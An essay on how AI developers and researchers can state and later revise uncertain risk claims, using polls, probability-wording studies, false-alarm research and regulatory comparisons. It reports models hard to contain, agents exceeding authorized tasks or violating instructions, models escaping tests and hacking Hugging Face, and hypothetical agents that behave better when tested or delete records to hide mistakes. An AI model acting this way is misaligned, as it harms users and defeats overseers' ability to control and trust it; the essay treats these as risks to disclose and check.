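On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. It said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

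"Many" employees could mean a few dozen or most of the research staff, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. The news report does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's "low" rating in August, because that rating covered models and events only up to July 15. But the Claude model that reviewed the August report found that senior people at the company had already disagreed about whether to raise the sabotage rating.

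In 1990 the British public had no way to learn that the government's advisers would not rule out a risk from beef. People can now read about the employees' doubts, but that information came from a news outlet's sources, not the companies' own assessments. Anthropic's policy does give outsiders something to check, though the company itself decides when the requirement applies. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analyzed.

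## How AI researchers should state a risk they are unsure of

The employees who spoke to Axios were warning a public that was already worried about AI and distrusted their employers. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. 64% of Americans think AI is developing too quickly, and 8% think it is developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Most Britons also have a negative opinion of AI firms, though they dislike tobacco and gambling firms far more (YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*).

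Experts share some of this distrust. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 59% of Americans, and 55% of the AI experts it surveyed, had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The questions differ too much to show whether trust has fallen since.

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, asked Americans about AI scientists instead of AI companies. On a five-point scale, AI scientists scored 3.65 for competence and 2.97 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.91 and 3.56 for scientists in general. The gap in trustworthiness is more than twice the gap in competence, so a researcher who responds to public doubt by displaying more expertise is addressing the smaller gap. People also thought AI scientists were less likely to share their values and more likely to cause unintended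 consequences.

Conservatives and liberals differed much less in how they rated AI scientists than in how they rated climate scientists, so AI researchers who state a risk carefully can still get both groups to listen.

### Warnings that sound like advertising

AI companies issue both warnings and reassurances. Anthropic has postponed training its next frontier model until January and asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help build their successors (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*). In October, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for broad access to AI (Linford, *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*).

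A suspicious listener can hear both warnings and reassurances as marketing, since a warning implies that the product is powerful and a reassurance implies that it is fit to buy. Either may still be true. It helps to ask what the speaker gives up by making the statement. Delaying a training run costs money, while an executive can warn of catastrophe in an interview and lose very little. Even an expensive step is ambiguous, because a company may delay a run for technical reasons and present the delay as caution.

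### What "very low but not negligible" means to a reader

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report described the risk from several dangers as "very low" but "not negligible". The two phrases give readers conflicting signals about whether to worry. Sherman Kent's intelligence analysts disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant even though they had chosen the words together, and the public has much less information for interpreting such phrases.

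Psychologists have studied this problem most closely in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which define "very likely" as a chance of at least 90% and "very unlikely" as a chance of at most 10%. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) found that readers took "very likely" to mean well under 90% and "very unlikely" to mean well over 10%, and that their interpretations varied widely. If people read AI labels the same way, a risk labelled "very low" will frighten some of them more than the company intended.

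Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating environmental risks*, found that people attached higher probabilities to the same probability phrase when it described a more severe outcome. An "unlikely" pandemic may therefore sound more probable than an "unlikely" software crash.

The phrase used to describe a probability can also imply advice. In *The Directionality of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Teigen and Brun (1999) compared two descriptions of a medical treatment. One said there was "some possibility" that it would help, and the other said this was "quite uncertain". People took both phrases to mean a probability of roughly 30%, but they were far more willing to recommend the treatment after reading "some possibility".

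Adding numbers to phrases such as "likely" helps readers understand what is meant. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found across 24 countries that readers' interpretations came closer to the official meaning, and to one another, when the numerical range appeared beside the phrase. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found that numbers alone worked as well as words and numbers together, and that both worked better than words alone. The words add little accuracy, but they may make a sentence easier to read.

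Readers can also use numbers to see when a word was badly chosen. Anthropic's August report called the risk from new kinds of biological weapons "low", though by Mowshowitz's account its range went up to 1 in 50 per decade. Many people would not call that low for a disaster on the scale of COVID-19.

### Personal probabilities and expert surveys

Some researchers and executives state their own probability of catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, said in 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Unlike Hinton, Amodei did not specify an outcome or a period, so two people could accept his figure while expecting very different futures.

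Surveys average out individual temperaments but can give inconsistent results. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. When they asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. When they asked other respondents how likely this was to happen because humans could not control AI, the median answer was 10%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is only one of the ways the first could happen.

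The result suggests that many of the researchers, though not careless, had no settled probability in mind and worked one out when asked, so the question's wording influenced it. A survey like this is good evidence that many researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, but it does little to show that the chance is 5% rather than 2% or 15%.

Specialists also disagree with good general forecasters. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap.

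### Should researchers give numbers at all?

A number lets other people check a claim. The same tournament asked about the chance of an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave about 2% and the experts about 9%. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard that year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). That is a reason to ask whether the superforecasters were also underestimating AI elsewhere, although one surprise does not refute a forecast of 2%. If both groups had answered "unlikely", nobody could have told that the experts had done better.

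The argument against giving numbers is that readers can mistake them for measurements. There is no record of civilizations that built advanced AI, so an estimate of extinction risk can't be based on how often extinction followed. A figure like 0.38% only summarizes opinions, but it can look like the result of a count. Some of the experts whom the Atomic Energy Commission consulted in the 1950s refused to give odds for a reactor accident for this reason. People also repeat numbers without their qualifications, as they did with the reactor study's one in five billion.

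I think researchers should usually give numbers even when they are unsure, because readers who get only words will supply their own numbers. A company that has counted failures in tests can give a rate with error bounds. Researchers who have only their judgment should publish the spread of their individual estimates in round figures, label the estimates as opinions, and give the reasons behind the highest and lowest. An average of 3% would not show whether everyone said 3% or most said close to 0% and a few said 30%.

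### How the international assessments mark doubt

Bengio and colleagues wrote their report with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. They separate risks that have already caused documented harm from risks that are more uncertain but could be severe. They also note gaps in the evidence on the first group. For example, AI-assisted scams and blackmail are well documented, but data on how common they are remain limited. They say progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at about the same pace, or speed up dramatically, and they give a possible cause for a slowdown and one for an acceleration.

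This is much more informative than one overall verdict, but the treatment of disagreement is less precise. Computer Weekly reports that some experts expect new work to offset job losses, while others expect much lower employment and wages. "Some" and "others" could mean an even split or one dissenter in a hundred. The IPCC has a more systematic method, in which authors rate the quality of the evidence and the level of agreement separately. Readers can then distinguish agreement based on thin evidence from disagreement that persists despite plenty of evidence.

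The United Nations' scientific panel on AI warned in its first assessment, published in July 2026, that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, according to Rudaw. This resembles the reverse of "no evidence of harm". There is no scientific guarantee that a bridge will stand either, so the phrase could describe a risk of one in a billion or one in two. The panel's better evidence was that agents had already violated instructions and that such cases were accumulating. Its warning would have been stronger if it had reported how often this happened and in what kinds of test.

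At the launch of the panel's report, a speaker told the audience that its numbers ran only through May and that this already felt like a while ago (United Nations). Other researchers could date their evidence in a few words too, which would help readers judge how stale an AI risk estimate may be.

The two assessments are not fully independent, because Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Both describe the same dilemma for governments, which may act too late if they wait for clear evidence. That is a good reason to warn early, though early warnings will often turn out to be wrong.

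### Warnings that did not come true

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to produce fake news, spam or abuse. Newspapers reported that the company had built an AI too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused it of seeking publicity. In the announcement, however, OpenAI had called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months.

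OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built and published a copy of the full model. Nine months without strong evidence of misuse was weak evidence of safety, since fake text can be hard to trace to the model that produced it.

Criminals now use AI-generated text for fraud on a large scale, so OpenAI was right about the hazard, even though its warning was premature for this model. But in the announcement, OpenAI didn't estimate how likely misuse was or give a date by which it might appear, so critics could treat a few quiet months as a refutation, and defenders could say that the danger was still coming.

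How much credibility a researcher should lose when a harm they warned of doesn't happen depends on how confident they were. Suppose a researcher states a probability that some harm will happen within a year, and a listener is undecided whether that probability is right or the researcher is an alarmist and the true probability is 1%. The table shows how likely the listener should think it is that the stated probability was right if the year passes without the harm.

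| Stated chance of harm | Before | After one quiet year | After ten separate warnings, all quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 48% | 28% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | Almost zero |

Someone who warns of a 10% chance of harm loses almost no trust the first time the harm doesn't happen. If a speaker says only that harm "could" happen, listeners have to guess how likely it is, and those who heard "will" may feel cheated if it doesn't. Even when each warning is modest, though, the losses of trust add up, so a field that issues many warnings should keep a public count of how they turned out.

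Weather forecasters have better data on false alarms than AI researchers do. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed or injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), volunteers decided whether to salt roads before a possible freeze. Frequent false alarms made them follow advice less, while telling them the probability of a freeze raised their trust and improved their decisions. Tornadoes and freezes come every year, however, so people can learn what a 30% chance of a freeze feels like, but nobody will get that kind of practice with AI catastrophes.

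In 2026 the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of concerns about hacking, and asked OpenAI to limit a preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while it assessed what the model could do. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI released that model to the public on July 9. If no major attack follows, critics may compare the restrictions to OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-2. That comparison would hurt officials' credibility only if they had described the restrictions as proof of danger, because a restriction described as time to run tests has served its purpose once the tests are finished, whatever the results.

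### Three comments on a halted model

In September 2026 OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns, including whether it stayed within the tasks its users had authorized and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* collected comments for journalists. The comments show how experts describe a risk when they have very little data.

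Fazl Barez of Oxford University said OpenAI had not publicly defined its terms, then gave a personal interpretation of them. Asked whether the flaws threatened the public, Barez said they could pose serious risks, especially if the model had access to real people's data and accounts. Readers can check for that access before connecting an AI agent to a bank account. But they cannot tell from "can pose serious risks" how often harm would occur.

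Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is vivid but assumes the missing fact, which is how often the failures happen. All brakes fail occasionally, so a carmaker needs to know the rate. Baronchelli's next sentence was the best in the collection, saying that what OpenAI had released "does not tell us how likely this particular model was to cause harm". It came straight after a statement that the risk to the public was real, so readers learned both that the risk existed and that its size was unknown, which a journalist quoting only the brake comparison would not have conveyed.

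Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield, Barez and Baronchelli all thought OpenAI was right to stop, but they disagreed about policy. Newman-Griffis argued that governments should set enforceable rules and that slowing AI down was not the point. Barez saw real momentum for a slowdown, and Baronchelli wanted to slow deployment while research continued. Researchers should keep disagreement about policy separate from disagreement about the size of a risk, because readers may otherwise mistake a policy dispute for doubt about the danger.

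### Do hedges help the other side?

Campaigners and companies can exploit admitted doubt. In 1969 a tobacco company wrote in an internal memo, "Doubt is our product." An AI company that opposes a new law could similarly quote a researcher's caveats, and an activist who wants a ban could quote "we cannot rule out catastrophe" from the same page. Statements with too many caveats may also leave ordinary readers with no idea what the expert thinks.

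These drawbacks are real, but they come mostly from vague hedging, which also reduced trust in sources more than numerical ranges did in the trust experiments. A range is also harder to misuse. An opponent who hears "considerable uncertainty remains" can claim that the danger may be zero, but would have to dispute the lower figure to claim this after hearing "between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 400". Researchers should attach each hedge to the number it affects and leave out general remarks about the subject's complexity.

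Readers don't seem to have gone numb to warnings about AI yet. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of prominent warnings. In the United States, a Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 74% of respondents agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it was definitive. They may well be just as suspicious of definitive claims from AI's makers.

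### One claim, rewritten

A company might say of a new AI agent, "Our agent is safe for everyday use, and we take the remaining risks very seriously." Here is a more useful version, with invented figures:

> Our agent sometimes does things its user has not authorized, such as deleting files or sending emails. It did this in 8 of 20,000 test tasks in October. We are 90% confident that the rate in ordinary use will be between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 400, as long as users leave the confirmation step on. We have not tested the agent with that step off. Our range is wide because people will ask for things we did not test, and because the agent may behave better when it recognizes a test. Two of our nine reviewers think the true rate could be above 1 in 400. Much worse accidents are possible, such as many agents together disabling a hospital's computers. We have no data on how likely such accidents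 are, and our reviewers' guesses for the next year run from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200. We make money when people use this agent. An outside laboratory ran the tests, but we paid for them and chose the range ourselves.

The test results alone support a range of about 1 in 5,800 to 1 in 1,300, with 95% confidence. The company raised the upper end because real use differs from testing. The size of that increase is a judgment, and readers who think it too small can dispute it because the company also reports the raw count.

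Publishing these figures puts a company at a commercial disadvantage. If customers give the agent 10 million tasks a day, the company has predicted between 1,700 and 25,000 unauthorized actions daily, while a competitor with a worse product can keep calling it safe. No single company has much reason to publish first. A rule requiring every developer to publish the same figures would remove most of that disadvantage. It would probably be popular, since 86% of Americans surveyed in a Quinnipiac University poll supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

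The statement is also too long for a headline, so reporters will shorten it. The company should write the short version itself and keep the range and the condition in the same sentence as the claim: "If you leave confirmations on, we expect our agent to do something you didn't authorize once in every 400 to 6,000 tasks."

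## How to commit in advance to revising a risk claim

Suppose a company has published a careful range for how often its AI agent does things nobody authorized. Three months later, the agent deletes one clinic's appointment records, and then another's. The company has to decide whether its range still holds at a time when a correction would lose it customers. It could have decided more fairly what would require a correction before anything went wrong.

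A precommitment is a public promise, made before the evidence arrives, about what one will do or say if the evidence turns out a certain way. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, which it dropped in 2026, was a promise to act. A company can also promise only to change a risk claim it has published. This kind of promise, a revision rule, specifies the observation that will force the change, the deadline, and the person who decides.

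Revising a claim usually hurts a company much less than pausing. A company that stops training a model may lose a year's lead, while one that corrects a number loses some sales and suffers some embarrassment. Competition from a careless rival is a serious argument against pausing, but a poor one for leaving a false figure on a website.

Whoever judges the evidence can evade a promise to revise a risk claim. When a marmoset caught BSE in 1992, British officials prepared to tell journalists that the case seemed to have no significant implications for the control measures. If ministers had promised to revise their assurances about beef after any "significant" finding, that judgment would have let them leave the assurances unchanged without breaking the promise.

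### Why people break promises they meant to keep

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why sincere promises can be hard to believe. A government that wants nobody to live on a flood plain may announce that it will never build flood defenses there. But once families have moved in, it makes sense to protect them. Builders can foresee this, so they ignore the announcement. A commitment is credible only if whoever made it will still have good reason to keep it when the time comes.

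A promise to pause has the same weakness. The developer has to keep it when a model is powerful enough to be dangerous, which is also when the model is worth the most money.

Let *K* be the cost of keeping a promise, *L* the loss a company suffers if others catch it breaking the promise, and *p* the chance that they do. A company that cares only about these costs keeps its promise if

*K* < *pL*

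If a pause would cost a company $1 billion, and getting caught evading it would cost $3 billion in lost staff and customers, the company will pause only if *p*, the chance of getting caught, is above one in three. If a correction would cost $20 million and getting caught avoiding it would cost $300 million, the company will publish the correction as long as *p* is above about 7%.

A vague trigger lowers *p* because nobody can prove that it has been met. Letting the company keep the evidence to itself also lowers *p*. An escape clause lowers *L* because a company that uses one can claim it hasn't broken its promise. The usual remedies are to set a penalty in advance for breaking the promise, for instance through a contract or a law, or to give the decision to someone who gains nothing by breaking it. Many governments let independent central banks set interest rates partly for this reason.

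A promise to revise a risk claim can be harder to keep if a company ties it to a promise to act. If admitting that a risk has risen from 1% to 10% automatically stops sales, the people judging the evidence have a very strong reason to find that it hasn't. It is safer to publish the correction first and decide about sales separately. The drawback is that the company might correct its figure and carry on selling, but customers, insurers and regulators would know the new figure and could act on it themselves.

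### Five programs out of 32

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programs that had revisited their own rules, as governments have long promised to do. They counted a program as planned adaptation only if officials had committed in advance to reexamine a policy from scratch and had systematically tried to gather new evidence for that review.

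They collected 32 initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and only five qualified. These covered air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition. In six of the others, agencies had promised reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any had taken place. Some agencies had changed rules without studying their effects. Others, such as the highway safety agency, had studied the effects but changed nothing. That agency's staff did not know of any rule that its evaluations had helped to adjust.

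The survey was exploratory and the researchers found many of their cases by asking around, so five in 32 is not a reliable estimate of how often regulators plan for revision. Some of the unconfirmed reviews may have happened without leaving a public record. But the researchers were looking for successes, and a random sample of rules would probably have contained fewer of them.

Air pollution regulation in the United States is a good example of planned revision. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency often ran late, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. But it completed them, tightening some standards and relaxing others. For soot and dust, it first regulated all suspended particles, then those under 10 micrometers across, and later those under 2.5, as researchers learned that the smaller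 ones did more harm. The scheduled reviews also gave Congress a reason to fund the research. If officials treat a decision as permanent, few people will fund a study that might overturn it.

All five programs separated the people who assessed the evidence from those who decided whether to change the rule. After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the cause, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. Congress made the board fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10s and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations.

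McCray and colleagues also noticed that pressure for these systems came from outside the agencies, none of which had enthusiastically promoted self-correction. Officials worried that reviews would cost too much, that companies would not take a rule seriously if it might soon change, and that the agency would appear to flip-flop. AI companies probably have the same worries, so few are likely to adopt strict revision rules without outside pressure.

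### The IPCC's glacier error

In its 2007 assessment of climate science, the IPCC wrongly stated that the Himalayan glaciers would melt by 2035. The date came from a report by the environmental group WWF, which relied on a magazine article. In November 2009 an Indian government paper questioned whether the glaciers were melting abnormally fast, and the IPCC's chairman dismissed it as "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC admitted that its 2035 claim was poorly substantiated.

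The IPCC then had to decide how to handle future mistakes. Its bureau discussed a correction procedure in May 2010 (IPCC, 2010), and the IPCC adopted one at a meeting in Abu Dhabi a year later (IPCC, 2011).

Under this procedure, anyone can report an alleged error to the IPCC's secretariat, which logs it and passes it to the scientists now leading the relevant working group. If they think it may need action, they consult the chapter's authors. If the authors agree that they made a mistake, they write a correction, with help from outside experts if necessary. If they don't think they did, the working group's leaders have two months to appoint a small review group, which then has two months to answer.

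If this group finds an error and the authors still object, the chairman has two more months to appoint at least three independent experts, who then have another two months. The deadlines add up to eight months, and several steps have no deadline. If there is still no agreement, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", a notice that describes the alleged error and explains that the dispute must wait for a later assessment.

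The contested erratum is a good idea because it stops authors from keeping a serious dispute secret by refusing to concede. But eight months is too slow for AI, where a company may have replaced the model by then. The IPCC also posts corrections on its websites but doesn't have to notify people who read the original. American nuclear regulators did better in 1979, when they mailed their correction to everyone known to have received the reactor study.

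A larger limitation is that the procedure applies only to errors the authors could have avoided with the information they had. They cannot use it to incorporate new knowledge, a restriction the IPCC (2024) repeated in a fact sheet. This makes sense for the IPCC, which writes a new assessment every several years and would otherwise have to keep revising the last one. It would have been of little use for BSE, because calling the risk remote in early 1989 was a defensible judgment that later evidence undermined. AI developers mostly need a procedure for revising judgments like that one.

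### What the law requires when a framework changes

Lawmakers have begun to regulate how AI companies change their safety promises. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's version is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of the California law. The European Union has a Code of Practice that helps companies comply with its AI Act.

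| | After changing its framework, a developer must | Regular review | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a material change and the reasons within 30 days | At least yearly | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Publish a material change and the reasons within 30 days | At least yearly | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
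| EU Code of Practice | Send the new version to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a log of what changed and why | At least every 12 months, or sooner if there is good reason to doubt the framework | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

The European code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement on August 2, 2026. The law firm Kennedys notes that companies must also reassess their frameworks when they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined those frameworks.

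The American penalties are small. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue. New York originally planned fines of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Europe's fine of 3% of annual revenue equals about 11 days' revenue, which a company is more likely to notice.

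The two state laws also let a developer change its framework first and explain afterward. A developer could drop a promise to pause on the day it became inconvenient, as long as it published the new text and its reasons within a month. The publication requirement would at least stop developers from weakening a promise secretly, but it would not make the promise much more credible.

None of the rules in the table deals directly with a risk claim that has gone out of date. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It does not expressly require a developer to withdraw an honest estimate that later turns out to be wrong. The EU code comes closer, because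 companies must update their report on a model if they have reason to think their case for accepting its risks no longer holds. But that report goes to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

A company that wants to bind itself could still use SB 53. Its framework must describe any criteria that trigger updates, and the state's attorney general can sue if the company does not follow its own framework. The company could write a revision rule into the framework and promise that any weakening of the rule will apply only to claims it publishes later. A court would have to decide how far these commitments bind the company.

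A dispute in September 2026 suggests how such a promise might work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one for loss of control. Because of SB 53, the complaint is about a possible violation of the law as well as a broken promise, although only the attorney general can take the company to court.

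Companies that risk a fine for breaking specific promises may write vague ones. California asks developers to describe how they "approach" each subject, while New York asks them to describe "in detail" how they handle it. New York has also given a new office the power to consider extra publication requirements, so the office might be able to demand corrections of old risk claims without a new law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft federal bill would override state AI laws, so these powers may not last.

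### A revision rule for an AI agent

Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that its new agent has a serious flaw that makes it delete records of its actions to hide its mistakes. Ordinary software bugs can also delete records, so one missing record is only weak evidence of the flaw. But the company thinks missing records are five times as likely if the flaw exists. It promises to withdraw its 1% estimate if the chance of a flaw reaches 10%.

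The easiest way to update the estimate is with odds. A chance of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Each independent incident multiplies the first number by five:

- After one incident, the odds are 5 to 99, or about 5%.
- After two incidents, the odds are 25 to 99, or about 20%.

The trigger therefore fires on the second incident. One incident isn't enough, even though it makes the flaw almost five times as likely as before. The result depends heavily on what the company assumed at the start:

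| Starting chance of a flaw | How much likelier a flaw makes each incident | After one incident | After two | A 10% trigger fires on the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 times | 5% | 20% | Second incident |
| 3% | 5 times | 13% | 44% | First |
| 0.1% | 5 times | 0.5% | 2.4% | Third |
| 1% | 2 times | 2% | 4% | Fourth |

A company that wants to avoid correcting a risk claim could choose a starting estimate of 0.1% or claim that incidents are weak evidence. It should therefore publish, with the original claim, its starting estimate and how much weight it will give to incidents, before anyone knows which choices would help it avoid a correction.

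The incidents must also be independent. If one faulty update deletes records at two clinics, the second deletion adds almost no evidence. Suppose that, given the first incident, the second is only 1.2 times as likely if the agent has the flaw as if it doesn't. The odds of a flaw are then 6 to 99, a probability of less than 6%, and the trigger does not fire. The company will be tempted to call every new incident a repeat of the last one, so someone outside the company should decide which incidents are independent.

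The calculation so far also ignores all the tasks that went well. Suppose that ordinary bugs cause one incident per million tasks, and that the flaw would raise this to five. If incidents occur at random, *n* incidents in *T* million tasks multiply the odds by

5ⁿ × e^(−4*T*)

Two incidents in the first 100,000 tasks raise the estimated chance of a flaw to about 14%, which is still high enough to trigger a revision. But two incidents in the first million tasks lower it to about 0.5%, because a flawed agent would probably have caused more by then. After a million tasks, it takes four incidents to trigger a revision. A promise to revise "after two incidents" is therefore incomplete unless it also states the number of tasks over which the company will count them.

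The company could publish this rule with its claim:

> We think there is a 1% chance that our agent has a flaw that makes it hide its mistakes. We will withdraw this estimate if the agent deletes records of its own actions without permission in two independent incidents in its first 100,000 tasks, or four in its first million. An outside laboratory will decide which incidents count, and users and employees can report incidents to it directly. We have paid it in advance, and we cannot dismiss it or edit its findings. It will rule on each report within 14 days, and if it misses that deadline, we will mark our estimate "under review". Within two days of a ruling that brings the count to either limit, we will replace the estimate wherever we published it and explain what changed. We will show the correction to every user inside the product and send it to every customer, regulator and journalist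 who received the original. Any copy of the old report that we distribute will have the correction on its first page. This estimate expires after six months unless the laboratory lets us renew it. Our calculations are below.

The claim has an expiry date because people easily forget scheduled reviews, as the six missing review cycles suggest. Without one, the old claim stays up after a missed review, and people may not notice. The expiry date means the company has to do the review before it can keep advertising the number.

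The rule could still miss a real flaw. At the rates assumed here, a flawed agent would cause two or more incidents in its first 100,000 tasks only about 9% of the time, and four or more in its first million about 73% of the time. The company should publish these figures too. Otherwise it could present a trigger that has not fired as proof that the agent is safe.

### Gamed triggers, unforeseen hazards and flip-flopping

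A company could get around this rule without lying. It could stop looking for deleted records, describe the incidents as user error, or release a slightly different model and restart the count from zero. Letting people report to the laboratory directly makes the first two tactics harder. The laboratory could also plant a few fake incidents to see how many the company's staff report. Incidents should still count against a new version unless the laboratory is satisfied that the company has fixed the cause.

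Employees may know about evasion before anyone else. SB 53 prohibits developers from retaliating against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. It also requires large developers to let these employees report anonymously inside the company. These protections help only if someone is willing to report, but they make a company more likely to be caught.

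Even an honest company may write a list that misses the next problem. California's AI safety law, SB 53, counts a model's escape from control as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the hack and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the hack.

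Under California's SB 53, a state department must recommend every year from 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The department does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the one that matters for this problem. In New York, the yearly report due from 2028 can recommend changes to any part of the law.

Aviation handles surprises better because the National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, without having to predict the causes. A revision rule could similarly let the outside laboratory open a review for any reason. Because that power is vague, a company could more easily dispute the result. The review could therefore oblige the company only to publish a reasoned answer by a deadline, while the specific triggers would oblige it to withdraw the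 claim. Such a rule would have been useful in 1990, when the British government could have had to explain publicly why it still considered beef safe after a cat developed a BSE-like disease.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, supports this combination of company disclosure and outside checking. It recommends that California build up the organizations that evaluate AI and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Without such organizations, a company might struggle to find an independent judge with the necessary skills.

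Frequent revision could also make a company look as if it doesn't know what it is doing. The officials who worried about flip-flopping had a point, because a hospital can't keep changing its software whenever an estimate moves. One solution is to use different thresholds for raising and lifting a warning. After two incidents in 100,000 tasks, about 105,000 more tasks without an incident would bring the chance of a flaw back down to 10%. If the company waits until the chance falls to 3%, it will need about 425,000 such tasks. Customers then hear about fewer changes, but some will have a warning in place longer than necessary.

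People also accept frequent changes when they expect them. The US Federal Reserve regularly reviews its main interest rate, and few people see each change as an admission that the last rate was a mistake. NIH could revise its recombinant DNA rules often for the same reason, but its news was mostly good. If an AI company raised its risk estimate every three months, customers would be right to worry about the product, even though the company was following its own rule for revisions.
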